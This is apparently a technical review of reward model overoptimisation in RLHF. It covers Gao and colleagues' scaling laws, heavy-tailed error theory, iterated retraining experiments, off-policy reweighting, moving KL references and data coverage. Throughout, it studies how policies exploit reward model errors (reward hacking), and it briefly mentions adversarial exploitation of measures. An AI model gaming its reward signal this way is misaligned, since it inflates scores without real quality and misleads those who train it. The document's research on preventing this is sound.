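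*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give long answers high scores, and the policy can then add words without adding information. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying their results to today's much stronger models.

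### How quality rises and then falls

Studying overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive, because tracking true quality throughout training takes many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of completions, marking the higher-scoring completion in each pair as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's scores from that model (the proxy score) and from the gold model (the gold score).

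The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope $a - b\log d - b$ to zero puts the peak at

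$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats. The gain falls back to zero at about 148 nats, and further training leaves the policy worse than when it started.

A divergence of 20 nats can build up from many small changes in wording without producing anything that would confuse a reward model. It means that the policy's completions are typically $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as they were under the starting policy. In a 200-token answer, that is 0.1 nats per token, so each token is on average only about 10% more probable. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The position of the peak is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method,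 but it isn't a safe limit for other methods.

They also tried best-of-$n$, which is rejection sampling with $n$ completions per prompt. The gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, with different constants. The team chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that its predictions held up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar gold score.

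Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher, while $a$ hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, perhaps because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

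Policies trained with the KL penalty did not get higher gold scores than policies trained without it at the same divergence, so the penalty offered no benefit over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment defined the gold model as correct, so these curves can't show the errors that arise when labellers' choices differ from what people really want, which is the subject of assumption (d).

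### Which errors make quality fall?

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, and read $b$ as a measure of it. They concluded that something other than independent, normally distributed errors must be involved, because such errors can't explain the fall. If 80% of any increase in score is real, a higher score always means higher quality, and the policy still improves, but by less than the reward model predicts.

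Distribution shift can lower quality, but it doesn't have to, because it makes the reward model wrong without determining the direction of the error. Suppose longer answers kept getting better, but by less and less. A linear reward model would overstate the benefit of extra length but would still push the policy in the right direction. Quality falls only if the score keeps rising past the point where quality starts to decline, as it did with padding. For the same reason, the inequality between $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ means that a better-fitted reward model exists for the current policy, but it doesn't imply that training against the old one will make the policy worse.

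Selection for error can also lower quality, or at least wipe out the gain, if we drop one of the two assumptions about the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large ones are rare but not exponentially rare. If such errors are independent of quality, and quality has much thinner tails, the completions with the most extreme scores are no better than average, because nearly all of them owe their scores to one huge error. Pushing for ever higher scores then returns quality to where it started, but not below it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail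 of the error determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

A KL penalty offers little protection when scores have a heavy tail. If one completion in a billion scores above 1,000, a policy can raise its average score by about 5 by writing such completions 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaving as before. This adds only 0.07 nats of KL divergence. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, writing completions that score above 1,000 just as often would add about 2,500 nats.

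The scores of real reward models don't seem to be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models and found that the distributions were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have increased a policy's KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raised its average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

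If the tails are thin, the errors must depend on quality somehow, and Kwa and colleagues think this is what lies behind the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. One of their examples shows how little dependence it takes. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no error on completions that are more than one standard deviation above or below average. On the rest, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 and average zero. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. Working out the expected quality at each score gives:

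| Score | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

Very good completions are rare and the reward model never overrates them, but middling completions are common and it scores some of them far too high. Almost every completion that scores 4 is a middling one with a large scoring error, so a policy trained to reach 4 would be worse than one trained to reach 2.

In practice, distribution shift and selection for error probably reinforce each other. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with best-of-$n$, where the starting policy writes every completion and the sampled distribution stays the same. But the highest-scoring of 10,000 completions may well be of a kind that was rare in the reward model's comparisons, and a reward model's errors should be largest on rare kinds. Selection favors completions that the reward model scores inaccurately, and training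 then makes the policy produce more of them.

The shape of the curve doesn't settle which explanation is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as divergence grew, and many runs with loose limits on divergence did best after only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$. The mechanism must be at least partly different here, because no reward model scored new completions from these policies during training. Rafailov and colleagues blame the training objective, which constrains only the completions in the dataset. If one label ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, a policy that splits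 its probability between A and B fits the labels no better than one that always writes a third completion that nobody has judged.

### What splitting the training into rounds could gain

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of iterated RLHF. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains $R(d/k)$, and the total is

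$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

Compared with a single pass over the same distance, iterating adds $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ as before, the predictions for one pass and for two rounds are:

| Divergence from the starting policy | Gain from one pass | Gain from two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| 20 nats | 1.79 | 3.03 |
| 50 nats | 1.54 | 3.50 |
| 100 nats | 0.79 | 3.56 |
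| 200 nats | −0.84 | 3.08 |

Two rounds gain more than a single pass at every distance and peak much later, at about 80 nats. Quality still falls eventually, because each round is a shorter version of the single pass.

The extra term contains $b$ but not $a$. If Gao and colleagues are right that $b$ mostly reflects distribution shift and that selection for error lowers $a$, then retraining repairs the damage from distribution shift but doesn't change selection for error. This makes sense because a new reward model can learn about new completions, but it will have its own errors, and the policy will select for those too.

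These predictions are probably too optimistic. They assume that every round is as productive as the first, but $a$ should shrink if the completions become more alike, because less of each high score is then real. They also depend on the least reliable part of the formula. The curve becomes infinitely steep as $d$ approaches zero, which Gao and colleagues say is unlikely to be true, and splitting the training into shorter rounds makes more use of that steep part. Taken literally, the formula predicts unlimited gains from enough rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance and did not test the prediction with a multi-round run.

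### What ten times more comparisons would buy

The alternative to iterating is to spend the same effort on a larger set of comparisons at the start. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a reason to expect little from this. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows only as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

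The proof treats the quality of each possible completion as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and it sets two limits on improvement. First, a policy that moves $K$ nats from the starting policy can raise its average quality by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it is optimised using the true quality of every completion. Second, a set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ completions and provides no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than always produce the best of those $2M$. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. In the most favourable case, where every compared completion is a possible answer to the prompt, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$.

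| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Divergence beyond which the comparisons are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 nats |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by 11%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 9%. Doubling the limit reached with 10,000 comparisons would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons.

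The bound stays flat beyond the divergence in the last column. It doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, because a policy that made the best use of its data would stop improving rather than get worse. The figures in that column also aren't recommended settings for PPO, because reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-$n$.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 completions per prompt. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. The first two are hard to tell apart here,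 and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger models. Under either law, each tenfold increase in data brings a modest gain.

The theory treats completions as independent, so a comparison between two of them gives no information about a third. A real reward model, however, generalises to completions it has never seen. The test used new prompts and completions, which required such generalisation, so it is a little surprising that the law fits so well. The team also increased $M$ by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons for each. The results therefore describe the value of covering more prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might help less.

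For iterated RLHF, the most important assumption is that pairs are chosen for comparison without knowledge of their quality. The compared completions are then ordinary draws from the distribution, so the best of them are not far above average. Iteration breaks this assumption because, in the second round, labellers compare completions from a policy that has already trained on the first round's results, so their average quality is higher.

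Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive collection to future work, so the two-round figures here are an inference from their proof. With 100,000 comparisons in a single batch, the limit on the gain is 4.9 standard deviations. With two batches of 50,000, the limit is 4.8 per round. If the first round reached its limit, and the second policy's completions varied as much in quality as the first's, the two rounds together could gain up to 9.6. If the standard deviation of quality halved after the first round, as it did in the example where the real share of a high score fell to one half, the total could still reach 7.2 of the original standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in a single batch raises the limit only to 5.4. This may be the best theoretical case for iterating, although a real round may fall far short of its limit.

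Iteration removes only the limit that comes from the comparisons. However developers gather the data, a policy within $K$ nats of the starting policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so a gain of 9.6 standard deviations would require at least 46 nats. A strong KL penalty measured from the original starting policy in every round could therefore cancel much of the benefit of fresh comparisons. Measuring the penalty from a more recent policy would leave more room to improve, but the policy could move further from the older comparisons, and the reward model would depend more heavily on the new ones.

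## Does retraining on new completions restore the reward model's accuracy?

Meta's reward models regained their accuracy each time they trained on a new batch of comparisons. That fits assumption (b), that new comparisons correct the reward model's errors on the completions the policy now produces. But other things besides the policy also changed between those batches. A simulated labeller, whose standards never change, makes it easier to isolate the policy's effect.

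### Four rounds with an unchanging labeller

Wolf and colleagues ran such a test on AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of language models, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the comparisons and supplied the gold scores. In each of four rounds, they collected 1,000 comparisons, one per instruction, and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran all but one setting with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

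The KL penalty hardly restrained these policies. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a divergence of 200 nats lowered the score by 0.02 points. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative when divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies trained from the same starting policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons their reward models were trained on.

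In one version, the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, so it had no more data in the fourth round than in the first. The policy also started from the same place in both rounds, so the improvement must come from which policy wrote the compared completions. This was the only setting with just four seeds, but the difference between a collapse and a positive score is large.

The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains became smaller and, for most designs, levelled off after about three rounds. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. One possible reason the gains levelled off is that, when developers keep all the comparisons, the second round doubles the data but the fourth adds only a third. The small policy may also have been close to the best it could do in 6,000 steps. The experiment doesn't separate these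 explanations.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring completions, which matter most for training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The distributions grew more alike as the policy's completions came to resemble those in the reward model's data, then diverged again as training continued. This divergence was fastest in the first round but occurred in every round. This suggests that retraining makes the reward model more accurate on completions like those in the new data, but that it must still extrapolate to others, as we would expect from assumption (a). However, this comparison can miss errors, because two reward models can produce identical distributions of scores while giving the high scores to different completions.

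### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on all the comparisons so far, on the newest 1,000, and on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from every round. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, and making it cover every instruction exactly once made little difference.

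Since mixing old and new comparisons helped only slightly when the total stayed at 1,000, most of the benefit of pooling probably came from having 4,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues also point to dataset size, but they did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, so we can't tell how much of the pooled version's success required iteration.

Wolf and colleagues also had very little data. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. That threshold came from different models and data, and Wolf and colleagues' first reward model evidently learned something, since the gold score was positive before it collapsed. Still, a loop with so little data would probably benefit from almost any extra comparisons. Meta collected more than a million for Llama 2, so keeping old comparisons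 may matter less there.

Pooling the comparisons didn't cause the failure seen in the example about answer length, where a straight line fitted to comparisons from both sides of the ideal length went flat and the policy stopped moving. This suggests that even a 70-million-parameter network could fit four rounds of comparisons at once. Meta's 70-billion-parameter reward models also learned new batches without becoming noticeably worse on old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines largely unchanged, so that labels from different months didn't conflict. A fixed gold model also keeps labels consistent between rounds, because its criteria don't change.

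Old comparisons may also protect against forgetting. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the policy and the reward model in turn. The paper suggests that first-round comparisons help the reward model retain what it has learned, while comparisons between the updated policy's completions and the previous policy's help it keep up with improvements in the policy.

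### Combining reward models from different rounds

Developers could avoid training on an ever larger pool by training each reward model only on its own round's comparisons and then combining the models. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining them: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights to make a single model.

With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both came close to the results of pooling.

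A likely reason for the weak results at the smaller size is that each reward model had trained on only one policy's completions. When the policy writes something typical of the third round, the models from the other rounds have to extrapolate, and a simple average counts their scores as much as the score from the model with relevant data. Larger reward models presumably extrapolate better, so their errors distort the average less. Combining scores also requires running every model during policy training, which takes more memory and computation. Averaging the models' weights avoids this because it leaves only one model to run.

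### Where the policy should restart

Restarting from the original policy every round was the safest choice. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When comparisons were sampled the same way, policies that restarted improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to falling entropy, meaning that after so much training, the policy's completions varied too little for further training to change much.

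A blend of the previous round's initial and final weights did better. It improved steadily on average but did not match full restarts, and it could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It improved considerably with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match or overtake full restarts after more rounds.

This is a hard test for continuing with the same policy across rounds, because by the end of four rounds that policy had been through 24,000 steps of PPO with almost no KL penalty, compared with 6,000 for a policy that restarted each round. Developers who stop each round before quality falls would start the next one with a much less degraded policy.

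Restarting also has a drawback in the length example. Suppose the step size is 0.25 and the line is fitted to the newest comparisons each round, but the policy always restarts from $L = 0.5$. Its lengths after the first four rounds are 1.25, 0.88, 1.06 and 0.97, and they settle at 1, where quality is 3. When the policy continued from the last round, its length approached 2, where quality is 4. The fitted line becomes flatter as the policy gets closer to the ideal length, and a flatter line doesn't push a policy restarting from 0.5 far enough to reach that length.

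A reward model that could fit a parabola to the pooled comparisons would avoid this, because it would keep both the steep slope at 50 words and the flat one at 200. Restarting and pooling may have worked well together because a restarted policy passes again through the kinds of completions that earlier rounds covered, so the old comparisons are still useful.

At a length of 1, retraining gives the same line as the round before. Such a model is called performatively stable, a term from research on predictions that change what they predict. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees repeated retraining will converge to a stable model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's completions. They note that PPO generally violates this condition, since slightly different scores can favour a very different policy.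 Even if the loop converges, the result may be poor, as with the 100-word answer.

Nie and colleagues describe a later loop at Meta that restarts from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint. Its supervised fine-tuning data includes recent models' high-scoring responses to recent user prompts, so improvements can carry over through the data rather than the weights. Flaws that the reward model scores highly can carry over too.

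### Reweighting old comparisons instead of collecting new ones

Fresh human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, proposes retraining the reward model on the original comparisons but giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, $\pi_i$ the current one, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ the chosen and rejected completions, the weight on a comparison is

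$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

A comparison counts four times as much if both its completions have become twice as probable. The labeller's choice doesn't appear in the formula because that choice depends on the two texts, not on which policy wrote them. Averaged over the starting policy's comparisons, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's completions. With enough data, the reward model therefore approaches $\theta^*$, the best fit for the current policy, instead of $\theta^\circ$, the best fit for the starting policy.

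These weights worked on the toy task with points in a square, where the policy came close to the best possible reward after three stages of training. In language models, they soon require an impossible amount of data. If the logarithm of each completion's probability ratio is normally distributed, then at a divergence of $K$ nats, $n$ weighted comparisons are only as informative as about $n e^{-4K}$ equally weighted ones, because a few comparisons carry nearly all the weight. The paper's main dataset of 278,496 comparisons would be equivalent to about 5,100 at 1 nat, 93 at 2 nats and fewer than two at 3 nats. The policies in these experiments moved tens of nats.

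Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama therefore flattened the weights, replacing $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

The fraction can't exceed 10, and the exponent brings it close to 1, so a comparison counts at most 1.002 times. If its two completions have together become a billion times less probable, it still counts 0.98 times. The paper compares this exponent to taking the average probability ratio per token, but for a completion of 106 tokens, the length in its chatbot experiments, that would require an exponent of about 0.01. Flattening the weights makes training stable, but it also removes the guarantee of approaching $\theta^*$ and makes the method very close to ordinary retraining on the same comparisons.

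The results were still good. Each stage retrained the reward model and then continued training the policy. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and measured how often each policy's completions beat the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | One reward model throughout | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
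| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The largest policy was trained with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each completion against others for the same prompt. The rest were trained with PPO. Only the first row averages several seeds. The standard deviation across its three runs per method was 2 to 3 points, so the gain of about 11 points is unlikely to be chance. The gains on instructions were much smaller. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and final judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4% over three stages. In a single five-stage run, the win rate reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, a levelling off much like the one Wolf and colleagues saw.

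The extra reward-model training added about 19% to the running time, far less than the cost of new human labels. But if the starting policy never wrote a certain kind of completion, reweighting its comparisons can't show what labellers think of that kind. The paper doesn't compare reweighting with collecting new comparisons, so it doesn't establish how much of the benefit of a new round reweighting provides.

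### How much comes from moving the KL reference?

After each stage, the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the starting policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested this change separately by keeping the original reward model and updating only the reference policy.

| Version, Pythia 1B on summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
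| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The value network is the part of PPO that predicts how well a completion will score. Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain. The other 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, and each version here was run only once.

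Those 4.2 points may not come from the weights either. The paper has no control that retrains the reward model with equal weights and moves the reference. Retraining alone could remove some of the score the policy had gained by exploiting the old reward model's errors, because a new model won't reproduce all of them. The paper's test of different exponents gives little sign that weighting matters. The win rate was 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001 and 72.2% with 0.03, which roughly halves the weight of a comparison that has become a billion times less probable. The values between them gave 70.0% and 74.3%. The paper didn't test an exponent of zero, which would have been the most useful comparison.

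A follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the case for the moving reference. It kept the reward model frozen and reset the reference at regular intervals, this time using GRPO with a tuned penalty. On summaries, the resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%, Pythia 2.8B from 68.5% to 76.4%, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters from 54.1% to 70.2%. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters didn't improve, at 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. The 78.1% is higher than the 73.6% that the full method had reached with the same size of Pythia model, but the comparison is imperfect because the algorithm and tuning also changed. The tuned baseline for Pythia 2.8B also suggests that the 47.3% in the earlier paper was unusually poor, which would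 exaggerate the gain reported there.

It is not obvious why moving the reference should help. The policy that exactly maximises the usual objective multiplies each completion's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward model stays fixed and each stage reaches its optimum, then after $i$ stages the factor is

$$\left(e^{r/\beta}\right)^i = e^{r/(\beta/i)}$$

This is exactly what a single stage with the weaker penalty $\beta/i$ would produce. But in the experiments, no fixed $\beta$ matched the moving reference. Reducing $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$ helped, but less than moving the reference did.

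Ackermann and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy also depends on how the policy moves during training. Completions that exploit the reward model often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy lowers the score a lot. Late in each stage, after the score has stopped rising, training tends to move the policy towards flatter regions. In a run with Pythia 1B, they labelled the policy's current completions with the gold model and measured the frozen reward model's loss on them. The loss fell late in each stage because the policy had moved to completions that the reward model could rank more accurately. The next stage then started from that policy.

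This explanation could also account for a result in the earlier paper, where retraining after every 100,000 completions worked better than retraining after 50,000 or 25,000. Under assumption (a), shorter stages should work better. The earlier paper suggested that the newly reset value network was inaccurate at the start of each stage, and both effects may contribute. No new labels arrived between stages, so the result isn't evidence against collecting human comparisons more often.

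The evidence for flatness is mostly correlational, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than text. Ackermann and colleagues also note that a flat region can still be wrong. On AlpacaFarm instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resetting the reference helped only the smallest policy. Policies with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of the time with resets, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Penalising steepness directly, without a KL penalty, worked better than either at every size, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

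Moving the reference while continuing from the latest policy may seem to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' advice to start again each round, but the strength of the penalty could explain the difference. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used $\beta = 0.05$ for the Pythia 1B policy, 500 times Wolf and colleagues' value. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two sets of scores may be on different scales. Still, a policy that a strong penalty has kept close to its reference is less likely to pass a collapse on to the next stage. Meta chose something in between, using a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as its reference policy, so the reference changed gradually during training.

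### Larger models and less consistent labellers

Simulations like these are good for comparing designs because researchers can repeat a run many times, change one choice and measure its effect on the score that defines quality. None of the larger trials repeats Wolf and colleagues' comparison of all three choices, so its rankings still come only from small models with little data. A 410-million-parameter policy may also be too weak to find errors in the reward model that a stronger one would exploit.

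The labels are also unrealistically clean, because a gold model always gives the same answer for the same pair, whereas people often disagree. Such noise can hide the effect of retraining. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained reward models on some of the judgements and tested them on others. Training raised accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but by at most 2.4 points when the test label was a randomly chosen annotator's judgement.

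Meta's monthly results also suggest that retraining mostly improves the reward model's accuracy on data similar to the new comparisons. Its accuracy on older batches changed little, though it should have risen clearly if the model had learned much about engaging conversation in general. Nie and colleagues infer that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

Another trial shows that repeatedly retraining the reward model can curb a bias, but with smaller gains in the policy's overall quality. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines cases where RLHF amplifies an unwanted bias in the policy's completions, and tests whether iterating reduces it. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four completions to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. A new reward model was then trained on the old and new comparisons together, and the policy was retrained from the initial model.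 In early rounds, the share of biased completions rose rapidly towards 100%. Later rounds curbed the bias, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

The bias weakened because nearly all of the previous policy's completions contained it, so in most new comparisons both completions were biased. Those comparisons provided no evidence about whether the bias was good or bad, and only diluted the older comparisons in which a biased completion beat an unbiased one. To correct the reward model's error directly, labellers would have needed pairs in which only one completion had the bias, but by then the policy rarely produced unbiased completions.

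## Which completions should be compared in each round?

Comparisons can correct only the errors they expose, so assumption (c) requires new completions to differ enough to expose errors. But as the policy improves, its completions may become so close in quality that each choice is almost random. The policy may also stop producing some kinds of completion.

### The cost of comparing near-equal completions

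If labellers choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, a completion that scores 1 point higher than its rival wins 73% of the time. It then takes about 15 labels to identify the better completion, meaning that its expected share of wins is two standard errors above 50%. If the gap is only 0.2 points, the better completion wins 55% of the time, and identifying it by the same standard takes about 400 labels.

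If 400 different pairs differ by 0.2 for the same reason, such as a clearer opening sentence, the reward model can learn from all of them together, so developers don't have to label one pair 400 times. A mistake about one near-tie also does little harm. But a mature loop depends on small gains. Before the public launch of Meta's character chatbot, annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor at most 52.5% of the time. A 52.5% preference rate corresponds to a gap of 0.1, which takes about 1,600 labels to confirm.

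*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) nevertheless argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label because they are the most ambiguous. This is true if the aim is to measure the size of the gap. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the better completion's chance of winning. The error is smallest when $p$ is one half.

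| Score gap | Better completion wins | Labels to show which is better | Labels to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 63 | 110 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 | 130 |
| 3 | 95% | a few | 550 |
| 5 | 99.3% | a few | 3,800 |

The size of the gap matters because the reward model has to rank completions that labellers never compare with each other. Suppose two good completions score 5 and 7 points above a poor one. The first beats the poor one 99.3% of the time and the second 99.9%, so labellers would have to compare each with the poor one about 900 times to show which is better. Comparing the two good completions directly would take only a few labels. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute to this effect the fact that earlier algorithms may need a number of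 labels that grows exponentially with the range of scores.

### Kinds of completion that disappear

Suppose a tenth of the starting policy's completions ask the user a clarifying question. If labellers compare 5,000 random pairs, about 900 pairs will contain one completion that asks a question and one that doesn't. Now suppose the reward model scores the completions with questions 1 point too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the usual objective makes them about 22,000 times less probable relative to other completions, or roughly one completion in 200,000. If the next 5,000 pairs are sampled from this policy, there is only a 5% chance that any of them will include a clarifying question, so labellers will probably have no comparisons that could correct the error.

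Scoring the questions 1 point too high causes a similar problem. Almost every completion would then include one, so only about 4 of the 5,000 pairs would contain a completion without one.

Real training usually stops well short of the exact maximum, so variety disappears more slowly than these figures suggest. There is little evidence on the actual speed. Wolf and colleagues attributed the failure of their continuously trained policy to falling entropy, and the *Alignment Tampering* trial tracked only one characteristic. Pooling comparisons across rounds keeps the old pairs in which completions still differed, but it can't create new ones.

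### Coverage

Theorists describe this problem in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy if the completions that the policy writes had a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the compared completions. If a better policy would write a certain answer 5% of the time and $\mu$ writes it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 500. Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best one is at most proportional to this ratio times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on its own data. If the ratio is ten times larger, the reward model's squared error has to be 100 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

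Fresh comparisons help by changing $\mu$. If one round of training raises the frequency of that answer from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio falls from 500 to 5 for the next round's comparisons. This only requires the reward model to be right about the general direction of improvement.

Song and colleagues also show why DPO on a fixed dataset needs more coverage than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. DPO can shift probability to completions that nobody has judged and still fit the labels equally well, as Rafailov and colleagues also describe. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples would detect this shift. When Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation policy, the policy's win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and its divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats.

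However, those samples were unlabelled. This sampling keeps the policy within the region the data cover, while new comparisons can enlarge that region.

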